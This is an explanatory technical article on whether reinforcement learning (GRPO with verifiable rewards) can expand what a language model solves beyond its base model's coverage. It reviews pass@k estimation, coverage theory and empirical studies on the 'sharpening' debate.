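# When reinforcement learning can solve problems its base model never solves

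## What coverage is and how it limits reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a judge of some kind scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. RL has long been used in games and robotics. More recently, it has become a main stage in training large language models, and much of their skill at mathematics and programming comes from it.

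In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a problem. If it never produces a correct solution, RL has no correct solution to reward, so it seems RL can only make a model better at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what happens in a single training step and what "never" can mean for a model that picks its words by chance.

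### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In RL, a rule that gives every possible next action a probability is called a policy. The actions are tokens for a language model, moves for a chess program, and motor commands for a robot.

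Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to give more probability to the token that really came next. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues this training on worked examples for the model to imitate. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) classifies the methods that can follow pretraining by what is used to judge the model's answers. SFT uses only examples, without judging answers, and teaches form. Preference tuning uses a second model trained to predict which answers people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact comparison with the known answer.

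*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) defines that program as a function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. This outcome reward doesn't show which steps were good, unlike a process reward, which scores the steps.

Together, the stages can improve a model a lot. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes training a model to write fast low-level code for AMD's graphics chips. The model scored 4.9% at the start, 10.3% after SFT and 33.2% after RL. In this dispute, the "base model" is whatever model enters the RL stage, which here is the already fine-tuned model that scored 10.3%.

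### One step of GRPO

Most language-model work in this area uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, or a close variant. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem with one another.

A step begins with a problem and a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts sampled from the current policy. Eight is a common number. The checker gives each rollout a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's own:

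A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

where G is the size of the group. The result is the rollout's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains as its value relative to its peers from the same prompt. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into about +1.73 and −0.58. Some variants skip the division.

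Finally, the algorithm updates the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in rollouts with positive advantage and lower it in those with negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. Implementations limit the size of each update, and some also penalize the model for drifting from the base model. With an outcome reward, all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a rollout has nine good steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong, the update lowers the probability of all ten steps.

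If all eight rollouts fail, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward doesn't change the model. The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this formally and treats the all-failed group as the central case, since it arises exactly when the policy has produced nothing to learn from. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that GRPO doesn't penalise a wrong approach shared by the whole group, because it only compares each rollout with the others in its group.

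How often this happens depends on p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. Rollouts are independent, so all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts and a success rate p between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups are mixed, which is why *DRIFT* (2026) treats that range as the one where GRPO reliably gets a learning signal. Below 20%, mixed groups quickly become rarer. *AMDKernelVault* calculates that at a success rate of 6%, more than 60% of groups give no gradient. It therefore gives partial credit for code that only compiles, so that eight failed attempts can still receive different scores. This works only for tasks where someone can define partial success.

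### Pass@k

The usual measure of what a model can do in many attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and simply running k attempts and checking whether any succeeds gives a very noisy estimate.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that nearly everyone now uses. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

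pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one, so what remains is the share that contain at least one. Averaged over problems, this gives a benchmark score. It is tempting to plug the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead, but that estimate is biased. The formula curves downward in p, so errors in the observed rate pull the average down.

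Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem shown in the paper, a single sample succeeded with probability 0.005, so a hundred samples would contain a correct program about 39% of the time.

Pass@k also depends on how the model is sampled. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before sampling. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

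### A problem solved once in 1,024 attempts

A model might solve one problem once in 1,024 attempts, on average, and another at the 6% rate from the graphics-chip example.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, p = 1/1,024 | Same, p = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 64 | 6% | 98% |
| 256 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 98% | over 99.9% |

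On a test with 1,024 attempts, the harder problem will probably count as one the model can solve. In training with groups of eight, only about one group in 128 contains a success. If the problem comes up twenty times during a run, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is roughly 14%, assuming nothing else changes the model in the meantime. So a problem can count as solvable on the test even though training almost never produces a correct solution to it.

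Reinforcement learning has better prospects with a large collection of such problems. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues use 128 problems per update with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If every problem in the batch were this hard, one rollout per update would still succeed on average. Dividing by the standard deviation would give that rollout an advantage of about +2.6, which would strongly reinforce it. Much of the dispute is about whether this would also help with the other 127 problems.

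These numbers hold for a true success rate of 1 in 1,024. Seeing exactly one success in 1,024 attempts does not establish that rate, and the estimator above would then give 25% for pass@256, not 22%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,024, 37% of runs of 1,024 attempts will show no success.

### Coverage, effective support and "never"

Coverage is how much probability the base model gives to correct solutions. Researchers use the word in several related ways that are easy to confuse.

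*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. On a set of real software issues, coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, without any training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers the term "success rate" because "coverage" suggests that each problem is simply solved or not solved. This is a good objection, since each problem has its own probability of success, p, and which problems count as solved depends on the number of attempts.

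Theorists define coverage by comparing two policies. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which any answer is more likely under the best policy one could hope to reach than under the base model. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one, and they prove a lower bound on the required computation in terms of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a less strict measure that does not depend only on the worst case. Their coverage profile is the probability that an answer drawn from the target policy is at least N times less likely under the model than under the target policy, so lower values mean better coverage.

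In the running example, let the target be the base model restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer is then 1,024 times more likely under the target than under the base model, so the coefficient is 1,024, and the profile is 1 for every N up to 1,024 and 0 beyond. Chen, Huang and colleagues also found, on a graph-reasoning task, that coverage can get worse during training while the model's average fit to the data keeps improving. A good pretraining loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model covers the rare correct answers.

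A language model never gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero. The network computes a finite score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has some chance at every position, and so does every finite string of tokens. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this observation in *The Invisible Leash?*, but add that many correct answers have such low probability that no realistic amount of sampling would find them. A sampler that drew tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would cover every answer in principle, but it would hit a given answer of 1,000 tokens only once in 10^5000 attempts on average.

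(Samplers can reintroduce true zeros. Yue and colleagues evaluate with a common setting that keeps the most likely tokens up to a total of 95% and discards the rest. A path that needs a discarded token is then impossible for the sampler, though not for the model.)

So "the base model never solves this" always means "not within this many samples". On Wu and colleagues' dice puzzles, the base model solved none with up to four attempts per puzzle, 2% with eight, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. Even if all 8,192 attempts at a puzzle had failed, the model's success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

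Effective support is therefore the useful notion: the solutions a model produces often enough to appear within a stated number of samples. The coverage limit is the claim that RL cannot solve problems whose solutions lie outside the base model's effective support. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that RL can reinforce a correct path only if it samples one, so the base model's pass@k limits what RL can reach. The number of samples has to be part of the claim, because the example problem is more likely inside the effective support than outside it at 1,024 samples, but almost certainly outside it at eight.

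### Three things called "new"

When someone reports that RL taught a model something new, they may mean any of three things.

The model may now take an action that it rarely took before. For example, it might introduce an auxiliary construction in a long proof, which the base model would try once in a thousand attempts.

The model may also follow a path that it never sampled, even though every action in it is familiar. Such a path is improbable only because it is long. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The probability of the whole path is then 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty such steps, it is about 1 in a million, and 1,024 attempts would have a 0.1% chance of finding the path.

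The trained model may also solve a problem that the base model never solved by any path. Finding a new path does not always mean solving a new problem, since a model can find a second proof of something it could already prove.

Pass@k doesn't distinguish between a problem that needs one rare action and a problem that needs a long chain of familiar ones. If a model always gets nine steps right but takes the correct action at the other only once in 1,024 attempts, its success rate is the same as if it got each of the ten steps right half the time. Both cases therefore have the same pass@k values in the table, but they are very different for training. In the first, the model has to try one particular action more often. In the second, it only needs to become more reliable at things it already does, and it can practise those on other problems.

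### Two ways past the limit

The argument for the coverage limit has two gaps. It depends on the assumptions that the training run samples as the base model does and that each problem can be considered by itself.

The first assumption may not hold if training includes more exploration. A model that tries unusual actions more often may find successes that ordinary sampling would have missed. Foster and colleagues call ordinary sampling passive exploration because it doesn't favour novelty and finds good responses only by chance. Active exploration means deliberately looking for responses that differ from those already seen. This is difficult because the space of possible responses is so large. The pretrained model makes success possible in that space, but it also keeps the search close to what it would already write. Yue and colleagues point out that almost any response far from this is nonsense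 and fails the check, so RL's own updates tend to push the model back towards familiar responses.

Generalisation undermines the second. All problems share one set of parameters, so an update from an easy problem also changes the probabilities on a hard one, even one whose groups have all failed. On the earlier path of twenty steps, if training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%, and the improvement carries over, the chance of completing all twenty rises from about one in a million to 12%. The model would then solve a problem on which RL had never rewarded a success. But the improvement may not carry over, because steps learned in one setting may not transfer to another, and choosing the right order of steps may be a separate skill.

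Researchers hold three views on whether RL can solve problems its base model never solves. The first, which Yue and colleagues defend with large pass@k tests, is that RL as practised is sharpening, meaning that it moves probability towards solutions the base model already produces and adds no new ones. The second is that RL can combine familiar steps into solutions the base model would practically never sample, and so solve problems that were out of its reach. The third is that the answer depends mainly on pretraining, because RL can extend a model only where the pretraining data already supplied the pieces needed.

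## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

People who hold the sharpening view agree that RL makes models much more useful, but they think it mostly helps models produce more reliably the solutions the base model could already reach. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues wrote that current gains "mainly come from improved sampling efficiency, and rarely expand reasoning boundary".

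Yue and colleagues limit this claim to RL as people practise it on language models today. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found a now famous 37th move that nobody had taught it, but the researchers have not yet seen language models do anything similar. They attribute this to sparse rewards, exploration that consists only of sampling tokens, and the number of possible outputs, which they estimate at about 10^10,000 for text and 10^768 for Go.

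### What pure sharpening would do

Wu and colleagues give an exact version of the idea in *The Invisible Leash?*. Suppose RL must raise the average reward on one problem while staying as close as possible to the base model. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.) The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one common factor and that of every wrong answer by another, smaller one. If the base model succeeds at rate c, the new rate is

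c′ = wc / (1 − c + wc)

where w is greater than 1 and grows with the weight on reward. For the problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, w = 1,024 gives a success rate of about 50%. The mix of correct solutions stays exactly as it was, so the model has learned no new one, but someone who needed a thousand attempts now needs about two. "Only sharpening" can therefore be a very large practical improvement.

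Since c′ is never below c, pure sharpening cannot lower pass@k for any k. What Yue and colleagues found in 2025 was a fall.

### The crossing curves

Most later work on the question starts from the study by Yue and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B) with published versions trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to AIME24, the 30 questions of a selective American contest. They also compared two code models and one model that answers questions about images, each with the model it was trained from. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME24 and another small contest set. Both models in a comparison received the same prompt, without worked examples.

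When given one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The coding results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation there because a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by chance.

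They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it over time:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The model became four times as accurate on the problems it trained on but covered slightly fewer of them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems outside the training data, coverage rose and then fell, but the changes were small, since one percentage point is five problems. All six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on this benchmark. Their data therefore support the claim that RL adds very little at large k, but not the stronger claim that the base model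 always wins there. RL had little room to improve coverage, though, because the base model left only 19 MATH500 problems unsolved at k = 256.

Less varied answers do not fully explain why the trained model loses at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still trailed. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped a little at large k, but not enough to overtake the base model. On held-out problems, the trained models' pass@1 also stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so they were still far from solving in one attempt what the base model could solve in 256.

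In the 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a model trained purely by RL that was close to the frontier in June 2025. It is well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and nobody has published a comparable test of those systems.

### Whether the solutions were already there

A higher pass@k shows that the base model gets correct answers, but it may get them by other means or by luck. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

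On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a published subset of a coding benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not.

The researchers also read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where guesses should make up the largest share of successes. The base model had at least one solution with correct reasoning throughout for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME24, after removing questions that a model could guess, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five of six hard problems and from the trained model on four of six. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the base model's coverage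 on these sets.

The third check used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from each model to two AIME24 problems and computed the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. It was about as low as the perplexity of the base model's own more typical responses. The paper concludes from this that the trained model's reasoning paths already lie within the base model's distribution.

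Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a poor measure for this purpose because it averages over tokens, so a single rare choice barely affects it. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the rest were ordinary, that token would raise the perplexity by about 0.7%. A solution could therefore look typical of the base model and still depend on a step that the model almost never takes.

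*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines 40 problems that a base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and that an RL-trained model solved more often. For each problem, one reader looked for a step that separated a correct derivation from a failed one, and another searched the base model's samples for that step. Twenty-six problems had such a step. In 25 of them, the base model had used the step correctly in a successful attempt, and in the other it had at least stated it. This is much better evidence than perplexity that RL made known steps more reliable. However, the study covers only problems that the base model sometimes solved, so it cannot show how RL comes to solve problems that the base model never solved.

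Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k they tried. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, so the lack of expansion under RL is not simply a defect of the measure. They attribute the difference to the teacher's solutions, which contain patterns the student would not have produced, whereas RL has only the student's own attempts to learn from.

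Wu and colleagues found a similar difference starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested on a set of olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 49 problems that the base model had not, and failed 25 that the base model had solved. After training with an RL method derived from GRPO, it solved 25 new problems and failed 61 that the base model had solved.

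### The zero-probability theorem and the count of losses

*The Invisible Leash?* is best known for a theorem about on-policy training, in which every rollout comes from the current policy. The theorem shows that a correct solution that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because no rollout ever contains it.

No real language model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, because a softmax never outputs zero, so Wu and colleagues use a small threshold instead. The result then only limits how fast a probability can grow, and that limit loosens exponentially with the length of the answer and the number of updates. They argue that the probability stays negligible as the threshold approaches zero. In practice, the number of samples sets the threshold, which was roughly 1 in 8,192 in their largest mathematics tests, and a probability a few times higher than that is easy to notice.

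The paper's stronger evidence comes from comparing several pairs of models. For each pair, Wu and colleagues counted the problems that both models solved, that only one solved, and that neither solved. They mostly allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, but 256 for the last model in the table.

| RL-trained model | Both solve | Only after RL | Only before RL | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
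| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some of the gains and losses are sampling noise, because when two models each solve a problem about once per sampling budget, one may solve it and the other may not, purely by chance. Noise should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could explain 16 against 23, since a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. The net loss is therefore clear for some models and doubtful for others, but nearly all of them have few gains.

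Wu and colleagues also found that a model's answers can converge while its wording becomes more varied. ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in a long RL run designed to sustain exploration, was on average less certain about each token than its base model. Yet the entropy of its final answers, which measures how widely they spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

Later counts are less one-sided. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used the same prompt template and length limit for the base and RL models. Pass@256 on 250 hard mathematics problems was 0.4 points higher after 100 steps of RL, a difference of one problem. RL therefore does not always shrink the set of problems a model can solve. This does little to weaken the sharpening view, which requires only that RL produce no substantial gains.

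### Which errors training removes

Pure sharpening does not explain the losses. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) offers an explanation based on a more detailed account of what GRPO changes. Fan sorts a model's errors on single attempts into four layers, according to what would remove them. Lowering the temperature removes errors in the first layer. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts removes those in the second, where the correct answer is already the most common one. In the third, the correct answer appears among the 16 attempts but a wrong answer is more common, so picking out the correct answer would require already knowing it. In the fourth, none of the 16 attempts is correct.

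Fan gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 150 steps of GRPO and measured each layer on MATH500:

| Layer | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature would fix it | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Majority vote would fix it | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer sampled, but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer never sampled | 16.4% | 16.4% |

All of the improvement comes from removing errors that can be removed without knowing any correct answers. "Never sampled" here means not sampled in 16 attempts, so the fourth layer includes problems that could easily be solved with more attempts. The layer's total stayed at 82, but some problems may have entered as others left. Still, the layer should have shrunk if this run had made many new problems easy to solve.

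To explain the third layer, Fan writes q(a) for the share of attempts that end in answer a, and a* for the correct one. The expected reward then splits exactly:

q(a*) = ½ [2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The bracket is the Brier score, which is used to grade forecasts and rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The last term is half the chance that two attempts agree, whether or not they are right. This term need not be harmful, since on a single problem both terms are highest when all attempts are correct. It can do harm when the model can't yet tell two kinds of problem apart. Suppose that 70% of a group of similar-looking problems have answer A, and 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. An honest forecaster would answer B 30% of the time, but maximising expected reward means always answering A, so the model stops producing the correct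 answer to the other 30%. Pure sharpening never has this effect because it treats each problem separately, but training a real network can, because the network shares its parameters across problems.

Other gains in Fan's experiments had even less to do with reasoning. One base model went from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH500 in 25 steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the question. In another case, most of the gain disappeared once Fan forced the base model to give an answer when it reached the length limit.

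### Matching RL without training

If RL mainly makes already likely answers more likely, better sampling from the base model should produce much of the same gain. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They sample from a sharpened version of the base model, in which each complete answer's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power. With a power of four, an answer that was 1.5 times as likely as another becomes about five times as likely. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and uses the base model's probabilities to decide which versions to keep, without a checker or any change to the model's parameters. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, describe the result as recovering the performance of RL-trained models by resampling alone.

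If sharpening the base model without RL can match RL's benchmark score, a higher score does not prove that RL taught the model something. A matching score also does not prove that RL works the same way internally, since two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems. Sharpening helps only when correct answers are already relatively likely. When the likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes that answer even more likely.

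Bangera and Gupta examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved at regular intervals during RL. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions to GSM8K problems, such as adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator, and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activations, to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the clean ones. When the mistake was an added 3, the probes' score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can detect change during RL, since it distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer with a score of 0.93, but it could hardly do so in the intermediate steps.

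The experiment is narrow. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of RL, so the experiment misses any earlier changes, and first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the rest of the run. Recognising a planted mistake is also a different skill from finding a solution. Bangera and Gupta add that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% (from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems) and take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The high starting figure supports their reading, but the rise, if it is more than noise, counts slightly against it.

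### RL as a change of preferred strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give the version of the view that best accommodates gains as well as losses. They treat a solution as two choices. The model first picks a strategy z for problem x, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction, and then carries it out to reach an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

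Under simplifying assumptions, it can be proved that RL creates no new strategies. For a given problem, it ends up keeping only the base model's strategies that work on the most training problems, with similar problems counted more heavily. It preserves the base model's proportions among the strategies it keeps. Suppose the base model uses strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and only C works on a certain problem. If training favours B and C equally over A, C's share rises from 1% to 10%, and the model becomes ten times as likely to solve the problem on each attempt. If training favours A and B, C disappears and the model can no longer solve the problem.

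Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They used another language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as the theory would suggest. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. In one programming problem, every base response compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search.

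Sixteen samples from the base model are too few to establish that a strategy is new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases. The theory can't show whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies, each with some probability from the start. It does show that reweighting those strategies is enough to produce both gains and losses in coverage.

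### What would count against the view

If RL regularly did more than sharpen, the trained models' curves would stay above the base models' at large k, as the distilled model's did. Gains would outnumber losses in Wu and colleagues' table, and Fan's fourth layer would shrink. A search like the one in *What Outcome RL Buys* would find decisive steps that the base model never wrote.

A lead at large k would still not be enough on its own. BoxNet, a planning puzzle with a strict answer format, is one of the few tasks on which RL clearly extends coverage. Cheng and colleagues' model rose there from 34% to 51% at 1,024 attempts, although it had trained only on mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL and its base model on the same task with up to 16,384 attempts, and ProRL led throughout, by 49.2% to 34.5% at the end. Pure sharpening, however, makes a specific prediction for such hard problems.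 When c is small, c′ is roughly w times c, so the trained model should need about w times fewer attempts to reach the same coverage. Their figures fit this closely with w = 32:

| Base model's attempts | Base coverage | ProRL's attempts | ProRL coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.8% | 2 | 15.1% |
| 256 | 20.9% | 8 | 21.0% |
| 1,024 | 25.3% | 32 | 25.8% |
| 4,096 | 30.8% | 128 | 29.4% |
| 16,384 | 34.5% | 512 | 34.3% |

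So even this apparent expansion looks like what would happen if RL made existing solutions about 32 times more frequent. The same result might appear if RL made each step of a long plan more reliable, as the rival view proposes, and coverage figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Clearer evidence would come from problems that the base model fails in, say, 100,000 attempts and the trained model solves half the time. The base model's success rate on such a problem would almost certainly be below 1 in 33,000. If the problem came up twenty times in training, with eight rollouts each time, the chance that any of the 160 rollouts would be correct at that rate is under 0.5%. If there were many such problems, RL could not simply have reinforced solutions it had sampled, and the ability would have to come from what the model learned on other problems.

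## What has been proved about the limit and what the proofs assume

No theorem rules out RL solving a problem that its base model fails on. The zero-probability theorem comes closest, but it applies exactly only when the base model's chance of success is zero, which is not true of any real language model. Theorists have also worked out how many attempts RL needs when that chance is small but not zero. For long answers, it can need more attempts than any computer could carry out. These bounds hold for the hardest problems that the theorists' definitions allow, so how well they apply to real training depends on what those definitions leave out.

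### Searching for a hidden answer

Foster and colleagues separately measure the number of answers an algorithm draws from a model, as a proxy for computing time, and the number of answers it has to score.

The algorithm should earn a high average reward without drifting far from the base model. Formally, it maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the base model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and β sets how heavily drift counts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy for this goal is pure sharpening again, with w = e^(1/β).

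The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any answer. For the problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, w = 1,024 gives a success rate of about 50%, so C is about 512. As β shrinks, the success rate approaches 100% and C approaches 1,024. C can never exceed e^(1/β), so a strong penalty on drift keeps it small. However, the penalty also makes the goal easier, because the best policy under a strong penalty hardly uses rare answers.

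Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that works on every task with a coefficient of up to C must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of answers at least proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2). Here d is the number of adjustable parameters. When d is large, the last term is no longer the smallest, so the number of draws must grow with C until C reaches e^(1/(2β)).

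The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. The algorithm may sample from the base model or from any other model it can get by changing the parameters. Changing them helps only if the new parameters point in nearly the right direction in a d-dimensional space, because otherwise the hidden answer remains too unlikely to be sampled. The algorithm can therefore find the answer either by trying one direction after another, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or by drawing about C answers from the base model.

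Poor coverage makes this search slow, but the search can still use little feedback. An earlier method called XPO adds a bonus for novel answers, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the square of d, however poor the coverage. However, Foster and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no method of this kind can always run efficiently. Their proof covers every algorithm that explores only with models of the type it is training, whatever bonus it adds to the training objective.

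Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids the problem by filtering. It draws many answers from the base model and scores only those whose features (the numbers the network uses to represent them) differ enough from the features of answers it has already scored. The number of answers it scores does not depend on C, and the number it draws grows only polynomially with C. For the models they study, good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for an efficient search. Scoring fewer answers saves a lot of work if each score takes a laboratory experiment. If a program can check an answer in milliseconds, most of the computation goes into drawing answers, and the number of draws needed still depends on coverage.

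### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al.) proves that a model's coverage profile governs best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. The coverage profile is the share of the target policy's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target policy. If the checker marks answers right or wrong, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N.

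If the profile at some level M is at most one half, 2M × ln(1/ε) attempts are enough to ensure that the success rate differs from the target policy's by at most ε plus the profile at M. For the problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, the target always answers correctly and the profile drops to 0 just above M = 1,024. The theorem therefore guarantees 99% success with about 9,400 attempts, which is twice the exact number of about 4,700.

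In the other direction, for any model and any N, there is a task on which the model's probability of succeeding within N attempts is lower than the target's probability of success by at least half the profile at 2N. The proof uses a task that rewards only the answers that the target is at least 2N times as likely to give as the model. Each attempt by the model then has at most 1/(2N) of the target's probability of success, so the probability that any of N attempts succeeds is at most half the target's.

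This settles what repeated sampling can do but not what RL can do, because RL changes parameters that all problems share. Chen and colleagues write that the minimal conditions for RL are unclear.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns where coverage comes from. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its training text. Training can reduce only one part of this, the KL divergence between the data source and the model. For whole answers, the divergence is the average log-ratio of the source's probability to the model's, and it tends to grow with length because small errors at many tokens add up. They construct a simple family of models in which, for some data source, any method that picks a model from the family has a substantial chance of a divergence of at least L/(4n), where L is the length of an answer and n is the number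 of training examples. If the divergence were the only guide to coverage, one would have to allow for a number of attempts that grows exponentially with L.

Coverage improves faster than this. If a source gives a certain rare answer one time in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 training examples from it never include that answer. The best-fitting model then gives zero probability to an answer that does occur, so the divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.1% at every N, because that answer is the only one the model fails to cover.

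The general proof uses the fact that a badly covered training example, one that is N times less likely under the model than under the true source, lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N relative to the source's. The best-fitting model's total log-likelihood cannot be lower than the source's, so there can be few such examples, and fewer still when N is large. The resulting bound on the coverage profile does not depend explicitly on answer length. In a path-finding experiment with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not.

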